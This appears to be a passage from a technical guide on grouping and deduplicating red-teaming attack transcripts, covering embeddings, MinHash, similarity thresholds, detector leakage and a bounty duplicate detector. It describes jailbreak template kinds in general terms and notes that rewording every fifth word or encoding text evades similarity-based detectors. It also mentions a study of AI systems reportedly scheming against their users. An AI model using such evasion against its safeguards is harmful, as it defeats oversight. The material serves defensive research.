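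Song and colleagues point out that information about the request may survive in forms that a linear classifier cannot detect, or in details finer than the labels. The transformation can also remove too much. If contestants attacked one request almost entirely with role play, it cannot separate the two and will remove some of the role play along with the request. Song and colleagues used the method to measure how varied a set of generated attacks was, so its value for sorting human transcripts is untested.

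It may be easier to keep the request out of the text that gets embedded. Dziemian and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to embed written descriptions of each attack's strategy instead of the attacks. A general encoder's sensitivity to subject matter is useful here, because the technique is the subject of the description. The weak point is then the language model that writes the descriptions, since it has to identify the technique correctly.

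### Matching new attacks to known ones

Several security tools use embeddings to check whether a new prompt resembles a known attack. This task differs from grouping, but it shows how well embeddings capture similarity between attacks when the wording or language changes.

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, collected 13,811 English attack prompts and scored each incoming prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any of them. They tested three encoders (BGE-M3, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3) on four public datasets of safe and unsafe prompts, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0 are more varied than the other two datasets, which consist mainly of standard attack templates.

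The table gives the results for BGE-M3. AUC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The last two columns give the share of unsafe prompts caught at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The ranges cover three languages and two translation systems.

| Dataset | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Caught, English | Caught, translated |
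|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Separation was nearly perfect on one set of templates, and most of it remained after translation. On the varied prompts it was poor even in English, so translation cannot be the main cause. Those prompts have no close neighbour among the known attacks. Alanova and colleagues drew their known attacks from the training portion of the first dataset, yet at the strict threshold they caught only about a quarter of the attacks in its test portion.

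The choice of encoder mattered most at that threshold. On the first dataset, with one of the Chinese translations, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of the attacks and multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8%.

The study also varied the number of known attacks, again on the first dataset. At a much looser threshold, using the whole list instead of a quarter of it raised the share of English attacks caught from 94.8% to 98.1% and the share of harmless English prompts flagged from 63.2% to 80.1%. This follows from the scoring rule, because adding entries can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it. Similarly, the more transcripts a red-teaming collection holds, the more likely a new attack is to have a close neighbour by chance.

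With the full list, the share of harmless prompts flagged fell from 80.1% in English to 29.0% in one of the Arabic translations. The prompts had the same meaning, so translation alone lowered their similarity to the English entries. Attackers can also deliberately word their text to shift its embedding.

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) compared a trained classifier with a simple lookup in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, an earlier NVIDIA paper released in December 2024. They used 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, and scored each method by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Looking up the nearest known prompt scored 0.79. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.83 with embeddings as its input. The lookup missed fewer attacks (12%, against 22% for the random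 forest) but raised over three times as many false alarms.

The random forest scored 0.96 on one outside dataset, JailbreakHub, and 0.28 on another, ToxicChat, where it missed 81% of the jailbreaks. JailbreakHub comes from the same research project that supplied most of the training jailbreaks, so the forest probably scored well there because it had seen similar templates in training. Newer encoders have replaced the ones in this comparison, so its exact scores are mainly of historical interest. But more than a year later, Alanova and colleagues also found a gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

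### Choosing an encoder

The standard test suite for encoders is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, ran 26 encoders on a selection of its tasks, including nine clustering tasks. They clustered the embeddings with k-means and scored the results by V-measure, which is highest when each cluster contains a single category and each category falls in a single cluster. Salesforce's SFR-2 scored highest among the encoders, with 66.7 out of 100, followed by F2LLM-14B with 66.5 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B with 65.9. Jina's smallest model still scored 60.4, with 212 million parameters compared with SFR-2's 7.1 billion.

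The top encoders' scores are too close to choose between them. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark, ranks 93 encoders and finds that only about 3% of neighbours in the ranking are clearly separable. Differences between tasks are more informative. Removing copies depends on pairwise similarity, so the best encoder for clustering may be a poor choice for it. SFR-2 scored 77.9 at rating the similarity of sentence pairs, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which also does well at clustering, scored 88.5.

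Developers promote the newest embedding models for retrieval, which means finding documents that answer a query. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, reports that NVIDIA's new model family led the retrieval benchmark RTEB on 30 November 2026. That result does not establish that these models are also the best at grouping transcripts.

These clustering tests contain no attack text. The nine tasks that El Assadi and colleagues used draw on scientific papers and online discussions, and the closest task to attacks in their whole selection classifies toxic comments. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports 162 tasks in the full suite and gives legal, medical, news, programming and web text as examples of its 20 domains. MTEB's overview mentions law, code and health care, but not adversarial text. The datasets in Alanova and colleagues' study contain attacks, but they test whether unsafe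 prompts can be identified, not whether similar attacks can be grouped.

A team could train an encoder on its own labelled pairs, and an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych suggests how to test it. They trained their encoder to recognise similar arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 74.13 when the test covered the same topics as the training, but fell to 50.65 when they trained it on two topics and tested it on the third. BERT, which processed both arguments together, fell less far, to 57.23. An encoder trained to recognise attack techniques therefore needs testing on requests that were not in its training data. A language model that compares two transcripts directly may do better on the difficult pairs.

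Off-the-shelf encoders need a similar check, which takes only a few hundred labelled pairs from the team's own collection. The pairs should cover all four combinations of same or different request and same or different technique. Comparing the average similarity of each group shows whether an encoder's scores depend more on the request or the technique. The pairs that share neither give a baseline score for unrelated attacks.

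## Finding copies by their wording

### Exact copies

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Identical texts always get the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. A program can therefore find exact duplicates by hashing each text once and looking for repeated fingerprints, without comparing texts in pairs. This would match T1 with T2.

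Dziemian and colleagues used MD5 hashes to remove exact duplicates within each pairing of model and scenario, so if a contestant sent one text to three models in two scenarios, all six attempts were kept. This suits calculating a success rate for each model, because each pairing is a separate test, but the arena's total can count the same text more than once. LLMail-Inject's total of unique prompts counts each text once across the whole contest, so comparing the two totals would not show which contest produced more varied attacks. Someone compiling a reading list would usually want duplicates removed across the whole contest.

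The program should hash the attacker's text rather than the whole transcript, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next. This variation also means that repeated attempts with the same text are not always redundant. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, many failed even on the model where they had first succeeded. The program should therefore store the number of attempts and successes with each hash, to distinguish a text that works three times in ten from one that works every time.

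*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines public collections of malicious agent skills and distinguishes three levels of similarity among them. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. They are not transcripts, but attackers copy and edit them in much the same way.

| Level | What counts as the same | Malicious items left |
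|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Nothing merged | 8,414 |
| Byte identity | Same SHA-256 hash | 7,562 |
| Normalised identity | Same hash after formatting clean-up | 7,539 |
| Structural family | Similarity score of at least 0.68 | 4,588 |

Exact byte matching removed 852 redundant records, and the largest group of copies had 54 members. Formatting clean-up then merged only 23 more. It standardises line endings and removes trailing spaces and surplus blank lines, but leaves capitals, punctuation and code unchanged. Leaving these unchanged makes sense for attack text too, where odd capitals may be part of the technique.

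Removing duplicates within each collection separately would have caught 671 of the 852 redundant records. The other 181 appear only when the collections are compared with each other. Two of the collections, MalSkillBench and Agent Skill Malware, share 69 byte-identical items, or 90 after clean-up. Those 90 make up 73% of the smaller collection, so adding it to the larger one adds far fewer new attacks than it has records.

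The comparison also revealed 34 items labeled malicious in one collection and benign in another. Wang and colleagues excluded them from the benchmark instead of choosing a label. Red-teaming data can also record the same text as both a success and a failure, though in that case both labels may be correct.

Structural families group skills built from the same template. The program replaces details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders. It then computes a weighted score, in which overlapping three-word sequences have the largest weight (0.36) and shared vocabulary the next largest (0.28). Two of the collections share no identical items, yet 26 families include items from both. Wang and colleagues use families to measure reuse and divide the data for testing, but do not delete a skill for belonging to one.

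### Overlapping word sequences

Measuring partial overlap is an older problem. In 1997, Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, proposed a measure for finding copied web pages. It treats a text as a set of shingles, which are overlapping sequences of *k* words. The similarity of two texts *A* and *B* is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in both texts together:

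*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Broder's name for this was resemblance, but most later work calls it Jaccard similarity.

The sentences "please approve the unpaid invoice today" and "please approve the unpaid bill today" each have four three-word shingles. They share two, "please approve the" and "approve the unpaid", out of six distinct shingles in total, so *J* is 2/6, or 0.33. With single words, *J* is 5/7, or 0.71. Longer shingles make chance matches rarer, but changing one word can alter up to *k* shingles of *k* words each.

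Broder and others tested the idea on 30 million web pages, grouping pages that were at least 50% similar. They found 3.6 million groups containing 12.3 million pages. Only 5.3 million of those pages were in groups whose members were all identical, so exact matching would have missed much of the copying.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied the same measure to text used to train language models. It reported that 3.0% of the training examples in C4, a large collection of web pages, and 13.6% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, were near-duplicates, even though the compilers of both had already tried to remove duplicates. For RealNews, they had hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, which misses a copy with a new opening line. This method would do worse on attack transcripts, because it would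 also treat all attacks that start with the same template as duplicates.

Many of the near-duplicates in C4 were machine-generated pages that, much like attack templates, were identical except for names, places and dates.

### Avoiding billions of comparisons

The arena's 271,588 attempts form about 36.9 billion pairs. At one million comparisons per second, the speed Leskovec (2024) assumes in the Stanford lecture course *Mining Massive Datasets*, checking every pair would take about ten hours. The work grows with the square of the collection's size, so checking the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's earlier competition would take about 19 days.

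MinHash reduces the computation needed for each comparison. A hash function assigns every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number is exactly *J*, the fraction of their combined shingles that appear in both. This is because every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts keep the same number exactly when that shingle appears in both.

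A single match or mismatch is weak evidence, so the program repeats the process with, say, 100 different hash functions. The resulting list of 100 numbers is the text's signature. The fraction of positions where two signatures agree estimates *J*, with a standard error of at most 0.05. Leskovec calculates that signatures of this length for 100,000 documents take up 40 megabytes.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. The program divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and sorts the texts into a separate set of buckets for each band. Two texts become a candidate pair if all *r* numbers agree in at least one band.

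One number agrees with probability *J*, so a whole band agrees with probability *J*^*r*. The probability that no band agrees is (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*, and the probability that the texts become a candidate pair is therefore

1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of 5 numbers and *J* = 0.8, one band agrees with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. All 20 bands disagree with probability 0.672²⁰, or about 0.00035. The program therefore misses only about one such pair in 3,000. Other settings give quite different results:

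| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.249 | 0.302 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.679 | 0.995 |

The first two settings both use 100 numbers. Ten bands of 10 produce far fewer false candidates, but they miss about a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8. Lee and colleagues used the third setting, which gives a much sharper cut-off but needs 9,000 numbers per text. False candidates only add computing time, because the program can compare their full texts afterwards. It never rechecks the pairs it missed, so a setting that produces too many candidates is usually better.

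The number of false candidates depends heavily on the clean-up. If unrelated arena attacks had a similarity of 0.05, 20 bands of 5 would yield about 230,000 candidates from the 36.9 billion pairs, which a computer can check quickly. If leftover scenario text raised every pair's similarity to 0.3, there would be about 1.7 billion candidates.

Lee and colleagues checked candidate pairs by edit similarity. They counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. They linked pairs scoring above 0.8 and treated each set of connected texts as one group.

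Linking can form long chains. In Broder's example, each draft of a paper resembles the one before, but version 100 is probably nothing like version 1. Wang and colleagues flagged 15 of their 4,588 families for possible chaining, including the largest, which has 146 members. Comparing each member directly with its family's representative would catch such cases.

MinHash is still a standard tool for cleaning training data. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) cites evidence that it generally outperforms SimHash, which reduces each text to one short fingerprint. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a common two-stage process in which MinHash removes near-identical documents, then a second program removes long passages repeated across otherwise different documents.

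For the second stage, Lee and colleagues joined all the texts into one long sequence and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Repeated passages end up next to each other in the list, so one pass finds every repeat of at least 50 tokens. This search is a good way to find a template that attackers have pasted into very different texts, but deleting the repeated passages from attack transcripts would delete the templates.

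### Errors on attack text

Shingles miss both the reworded T4 and the translated T7. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model for detecting attacks, reports a 27.1% overlap between the model's training data and a Russian set of prompt injections, but only 0.07% with an English translation of the same items. An audit of the English set based on wording would have missed that the detector had trained on much of its content in Russian.

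An attacker can also escape detection with little effort. Changing every fifth word breaks every five-word shingle and reduces the Jaccard similarity to zero, even though 80% of the words are unchanged. A bug bounty that pays for each distinct attack could therefore pay for the same attack more than once. Encoding has a similar effect unless the clean-up step decodes the text first.

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) uses a set of attacks to test a detector only if at most 5% of the set's prompts share a 13-word sequence with the other sets and at most 5% have a close match by embedding.

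Wording can also make two attacks look more alike than they are. Suppose T5 and T6 are each 300 words long and differ only in a ten-word request. Each has 296 five-word shingles, and the changed request affects 14 of them. The attacks therefore share 282 of the 310 shingles that appear in either one, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.91. Their edit similarity is about 0.97. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, the program would almost certainly merge them. If the request matters, the program should compare it separately before merging.

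The same problem can affect harmless text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro tested a stricter rule for near-matches, but the rule removed too many benign Russian prompts paired with attacks on the same topic. Those pairs teach a detector to tell similar texts apart.

Comparing wording can miss copies of an attack when they are hidden in different long documents. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compares 311 test attacks with 1,342 training attacks using four-word shingles. The highest similarity was 0.39, below the paper's cut-off of 0.5, so the check found no near-duplicates. But the closest pair used the same attack template, once inside a research abstract and once inside a list of symptoms.

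Broder's second measure, containment, helps here. It divides the number of shared shingles by the number in *A* alone:

*C* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

Suppose a 50-shingle attack appears in two unrelated documents, each with 150 other shingles. The documents have a Jaccard similarity of 50/350, or 0.14. If the team has the attack as a separate text, its containment in each document is 1. When the team doesn't know where the attack begins and ends, a suffix array can find the shared passage if it is long enough.

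Very short texts need a separate matching rule. In one of the collections Lee and colleagues searched, 90% of the texts were under 50 tokens, so the search for 50-token passages could not match them even when they were identical. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) removes a test prompt if more than half of its tokens fall in eight-token sequences shared with a single training message, and uses exact matching for prompts too short to have such a sequence. The overlap test still matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones.

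### Success rates with and without copies

Suppose a contest records 1,000 attempts and 100 successes. One template accounts for 600 of the attempts and 90 of the successes, and the other 400 attempts are all different attacks.

| Method | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every attempt | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Count the template once, as a success | 11 | 401 | 2.7% |
| Count only the template's attempts | 90 | 600 | 15% |
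| Leave the template out | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |

The 10% figure is the share of all attempts in this contest that succeeded, so it depends on how often contestants chose the template as well as how well the model resisted it. The 2.7% figure is the share of distinct attacks that worked at least once. Neither figure predicts how often attacks will succeed after release, because real attackers may use the template more or less often than the contestants did.

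The raw rate can mislead people who compare models. Suppose a second model is as vulnerable as the first, failing against 15% of template attempts and 2.5% of the others, but contestants used the template against it in only 200 of 1,000 attempts. Attacks would succeed 30 times with the template and 20 times without it, for a rate of 5%. The second model would look twice as robust as the first only because contestants used the template on it less often. Reporting the template's rate separately prevents this mistake.

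Counting the template once introduces a different bias, because the template had 600 chances to succeed and each of the other attacks had one. Even a template that worked 1% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 600 attempts, and would then count as a successful attack. A team could correct for this by rerunning one representative of every group the same number of times.

Copies also make results look more precise than they are. The usual formula gives the 10% rate a 95% confidence interval of about 8.1% to 11.9%, but it assumes 1,000 independent attempts. If the model's developer blocks the template, most of the successes could disappear at once. Repeatedly resampling whole groups instead of single attempts gives a wider and more realistic interval.

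### Copies in training and test sets

Many teams use attack transcripts to train a detector and set some aside to test it. If copies of one attack are in both sets, the detector can score well by recognising text it has already seen. Assigning transcripts at random makes it nearly certain that copies of a popular template will be split between the sets. With an 80/20 split, the chance that all 63 attacks from the arena's most common template end up in the same set is less than one in a million. Even two copies have a 32% chance of being split.

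Lee and colleagues measured this effect in ordinary language models. They found that 4.6% of the examples set aside for checking models in C4, and 14.4% of those in RealNews, had a near-duplicate in the training data. They also tested Transformer-XL, an older language model, on a collection of news sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 10.1 on examples with a near-duplicate in training and 23.6 on unique ones.

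Copies of harmless prompts also matter because they can make false alarms look rarer. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) finds a 10.5% rate of exact duplicates across its datasets, all of them benign prompts such as common instructions and email headers.

The remedy is to form the groups first, then assign each whole group to one side of the train/test split. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* does this with templates. It removes every template from the test that produced any prompt matching the training data, which eliminated 18 of 114 templates.

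Keeping examples that share a template on the same side of the train/test split may lower a detector's score only slightly. When Wang and colleagues split their data at random, 540 structural families had members on more than one side, and their best detector averaged an F1 of 0.932 across malicious and benign skills. Keeping each malicious family on one side reduced this to 0.916, but testing on collections absent from training reduced it to 0.665. On those collections, the detector still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. New collections differ in many ways besides their templates, including writing style and the proportion of malicious skills, so the larger drop has no single cause.

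*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found a similar pattern for PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector. Its published training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half of the BIPIA benchmark and none from the test half. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks from both halves and 95.1% of those from the test half alone. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, it caught only 2.1%.

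Removing the known copies therefore hardly changed PIGuard's BIPIA score. Liu attributes this to the two halves coming from the same generator and appearing in the same kinds of emails, tables and code. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in a third benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed those attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the ones it had not. In this case, training on an attack's wording gave no advantage once the surrounding text was new. A red team can test for the same weakness by holding out whole scenarios or contests as well as whole templates.

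## Setting the similarity threshold for paraphrased copies

Embeddings can catch reworded copies such as T4, which a comparison of wording misses. But paraphrases rarely have a similarity score of exactly 1, and two different attacks with the same request can score nearly as high as a paraphrase. Removing paraphrased copies therefore depends on the duplicate threshold, the score above which two transcripts count as the same attack.

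### From scores to groups

The program first finds each transcript's nearest neighbours, which are the transcripts with the highest cosine similarity to it. It keeps the pairs that score above the threshold, combines them into groups and chooses a representative for each group.

The arena's 8,648 successful attacks form about 37 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can score in seconds. Larger collections need a shortcut, and a common one comes from *SemDeDup* (Abbas and colleagues, 2023), which introduced embedding-based removal of "semantic duplicates" from training data. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the program sorts the embeddings into clusters with k-means, compares pairs only within each cluster, and keeps one text from each group of matches. If the arena's 271,588 attempts fell into 1,000 equal clusters, the program would compare about 37 million pairs instead of 36.9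 billion, but it would never compare copies that fell into different clusters.

Other tools use an approximate index, which finds most of a text's close neighbours without comparing it to every other text. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language model research, reports that one such library, SemHash, processed 1.8 million Wikipedia records in 83 seconds without a graphics processor. Gray Swan's earlier competition produced about 1.8 million attempts, so computing time is rarely a problem.

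*SemDeDup* removed half of a subset of LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, with minimal loss of performance in the models trained on the rest. This result is little help in choosing a safe threshold for attack transcripts. Removing one image by mistake from a training set of millions usually does little harm, but removing a transcript by mistake may delete the only record of a weakness.

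### How links form chains

Combining pairs into groups can put quite different attacks together. In an invented example, attack A is T3, in which a story about a hurried colleague leads to the request about the unpaid invoice. Attack B puts the same story and request inside the role-play template of T5. Attack C is T6, which uses that template to request a false product review. A and B have a similarity score of 0.83, B and C score 0.81, and A and C score only 0.35.

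The simplest way to form groups is to link every pair of texts above the threshold and put all connected texts in one group, called a connected component. Lee and colleagues did this with edit similarity. With a threshold of 0.8, A and C end up in the same group because both link to B. If B becomes the representative, the false review disappears from the reading list.

Two links limit how far apart the ends can be, because the angle between A and C is at most the sum of the other two angles. If both links score at least *t*, the similarity of A and C is at least

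2*t*² − 1

With a threshold of 0.8, two texts that each match a third can have a cosine similarity to each other as low as 0.28. This minimum rises to 0.62 for a threshold of 0.9 and to about 0.81 for 0.95. Each further link lowers it, so a long enough chain of matches can join texts with nothing in common.

Average linkage is stricter. It starts with every text in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average similarity between their members, stopping when no average reaches the threshold. Here it merges A and B at 0.83. C's average similarity to that pair is (0.81 + 0.35) / 2, or 0.58, so C stays separate.

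This has drawbacks too. If B and C had scored 0.84, they would have merged first and left A on its own, so a tiny change in one score can rearrange the groups. An average above the threshold can also include individual pairs below it. Storing every pairwise score for all the arena's attempts takes around 150 gigabytes of memory.

A team can avoid the memory problem by first finding the connected components and then running average linkage inside each one. Apart from ties, this gives the same groups as running it on the whole collection, because the average similarity between two groups cannot reach the threshold unless at least one pair does.

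### 0DIN's duplicate detector

0DIN built its encoder to recognise duplicate bounty reports and has published the encoder's error rates at nine thresholds. 0DIN made the encoder by further training multilingual-e5-base, a general model with about 278 million parameters, in two stages.

The first stage trained the encoder on 161,396 pairs from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024). Each pair consists of a plain harmful request and an attack that disguises the same request. Training used 16 pairs at a time and adjusted the encoder so that each request scored higher with its own attack than with the other 15. Because those 15 attacks mostly concern unrelated subjects, this stage provides many examples for learning to recognise a disguised request, but few for learning to separate attacks whose requests are related but not the same.

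The second stage used 9,598 pairs from 0DIN's own collection of reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled about 34% of them as duplicates. Let *d* be 1 minus the cosine similarity of a pair. Training reduces

*d*² / 2 for duplicates, and max(0.5 − *d*, 0)² / 2 for other pairs.

Two different attacks with a similarity of 0.7 have a distance *d* of 0.3 and add 0.02 to the training loss. A pair of different attacks with a similarity of 0.5 or less adds nothing. Training therefore pulls duplicates towards a similarity of 1 but pushes other pairs only down to 0.5, so a good threshold probably lies between those values.

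A single language model produced the labels, and 0DIN notes that this may affect the encoder's calibration. The choice of pairs may be another weakness, because 0DIN considered only those that scored at least 0.5 on an existing similarity measure. Any duplicates that scored lower never entered the second stage.

For the test, people labelled 55 pairs of reports, of which 10 were duplicates. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, and recall is the share of duplicates that the encoder flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

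| Threshold | Duplicates found (of 10) | False matches (of 45) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 28 | 0.243 | 0.90 | 0.383 |
| 0.55 | 8 | 18 | 0.308 | 0.80 | 0.444 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 13 | 0.381 | 0.80 | 0.516 |
| 0.65 | 8 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.615 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 5 | 0.615 | 0.80 | 0.696 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.556 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.40 | 0.533 |
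| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.30 | 0.462 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.10 | 0.182 |

F1 peaks at 0.70, where the encoder finds eight of the ten duplicates and makes five false matches. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes two of the false matches but misses three more duplicates. At 0.85 there are no false matches, but the encoder finds only three duplicates.

OpenAI's general encoder, text-embedding-3-large, does best at a threshold of 0.80, with an F1 of 0.462. It finds three duplicates and makes no false matches, the same result as 0DIN's specialised encoder at 0.85. The specialised encoder therefore does better on this test only when it finds more duplicates and also makes some false matches. It would not have helped a team that merges automatically and cannot accept any wrong merges.

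0DIN also tested earlier versions built on a smaller model. After only the first training stage, the small version found all ten duplicates at its best threshold, but it also produced 20 false matches. The best small version trained with both stages found six duplicates and produced four false matches, for an F1 of 0.600. Moving to the larger model raised the F1 to 0.696.

### Ten duplicates and seven million pairs

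Small samples make all these figures uncertain. Finding eight of ten duplicates gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 44% to 97%. The interval for precision at 0.70, based on 13 flagged pairs, runs from about 32% to 86%. Even the perfect precision at 0.85 is weak evidence, because zero false matches among 45 pairs is compatible with an underlying false-match rate of nearly 8%.

0DIN also picked the best threshold using the same 55 pairs on which it reports the score, which tends to inflate the results for every encoder in the comparison. 0DIN itself cautions that one pair more or less changes the figures considerably.

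A bigger problem is that the encoder's false-match rate of 11% and precision of 0.615 on the test pairs don't carry over to a search of the whole corpus. The 11% comes from 5 wrong matches among 45 non-duplicates at a threshold of 0.70. The corpus has 3,749 reports, which form about 7 million pairs, so the same rate would produce about 780,000 false matches. The real number must be far smaller, since most reports have little in common and the test pairs were presumably harder to tell apart than random ones.

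Suppose the corpus contains 300 duplicate pairs and the encoder finds 80% of them, or 240. If it also wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the other pairs, that adds about 700 false matches, and precision falls to about 25%. Keeping precision at 0.615 would require no more than about 150 false matches, or one in 47,000 pairs. A test set of 55 pairs is too small to distinguish between these two false-match rates.

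The same arithmetic applies to attack detectors. Half of the alerts from SusFactor, 0DIN's classifier for suspicious prompts, are correct when 9.3% of the prompts are attacks. When only 1% are attacks, about nine in ten alerts are false. Duplicates usually make up much less than 1% of the pairs in a collection.

Chaining makes false matches more harmful. If false matches occurred at random in a collection of *n* texts, random graph theory predicts that the connected components would start to join into one giant group once more than about 1 in *n* pairs matched. That threshold is about 1,900 false matches for 3,749 reports, and a false-match rate of only 1 in 271,588 for the arena's attempts. In practice, false matches are concentrated around popular subjects, so large chains may form there even earlier.

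A similarity threshold can stop working as a collection grows, even if the encoder stays the same. If the collection doubles and the error rate per pair stays constant, each transcript gets twice as many false links.

### Thresholds in use

Published thresholds vary widely, partly because the scores come from different kinds of text. The lowest cited here is from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which grouped social media posts about AI systems that had apparently acted against their users' wishes. The highest is from *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning web text and gives 0.95 as a typical threshold for training data.

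| Source | Text compared | Encoding | Threshold | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Summaries of incident posts | Word frequencies | 0.45 | Average linkage, then two further stages |
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Definitions of techniques | Nomic Embed | 0.75 | Clusters of similar definitions |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Successful attack texts | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.80 | Connected components |
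| *CuraWeb*, on earlier methods | Web pages | Embeddings | 0.95 | Removal above the threshold |

#### Technique definitions

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* looked for techniques in 16,854 harmful prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 listed the techniques in each prompt and defined any new ones, which produced 105,438 items. Clustering at a similarity threshold of 0.75 reduced these to 5,688. The clustering compared definitions instead of names because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same technique very different names.

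The arena's organisers ended up with only 27 strategies. People attacking chatbots may use more techniques than the arena's contestants did, but they are unlikely to use 200 times as many. Most of the difference in counts probably comes from how finely each project divided its techniques, so a count of "unique techniques" means little without the similarity threshold used to produce it.

The same paper uses a similarity threshold of 0.75 to decide whether an automated attack method has found several different attacks or one attack several times. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, the WildTeaming method succeeded on 93.1% of harmful requests and PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its own attacks, succeeded on 94.3%. The paper also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five different successful attacks within 30 tries. The average of these five rates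 was 88.1% for WildTeaming and 59.5% for PAIR.

That gap may depend heavily on the threshold. WildTeaming's first five successful attacks had an average similarity of 0.722 and PAIR's had 0.790, so the averages fall on either side of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.85, many more of PAIR's attacks would probably count as different. The result for AutoDAN, which evolves new attacks from human-written ones, depends less on the threshold. Its successful attacks had an average similarity of 0.972, so almost any threshold would treat most of them as copies.

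#### Shared templates in the arena

Dziemian and colleagues found the five shared templates by embedding the arena's successful attacks, linking pairs with a similarity above 0.8, and keeping only connected components that spanned at least three scenarios.

| Template, in general terms | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.920 |
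| Harmless opening followed by malicious commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.845 |
| Eye-catching formatting that presents overriding rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the usual guidelines | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.829 |
| Invented modes that govern how the model reads its rules | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.991 |

The largest group has an average similarity of 0.920, well above the threshold, and all 63 of its attacks came from one participant, so they very likely share a template. The groups averaging 0.829 and 0.833 are looser and may contain some pairs below 0.8 that are connected only through other attacks. But three of the four smaller groups also each came from a single participant, which makes accidental chaining less likely.

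The exception is the group of 19, which came from nine participants. Its attacks begin with harmless material such as job applications, so some of their similarity may come from this cover text rather than from a shared template. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may also have written similar templates because they knew the same published techniques.

A loose threshold did little harm in this search because the organisers wanted to find templates and did not delete any attacks. Someone using the same links to shorten a reading list would need to check whether the 63 attacks, which cover 21 scenarios, contain 21 different requests worth keeping.

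#### Incident reports in three stages

Shaffer Shane and colleagues started with 895 posts that a language model had rated as credible evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the user or developer. Many posts described the same event, and the researchers wanted to count events.

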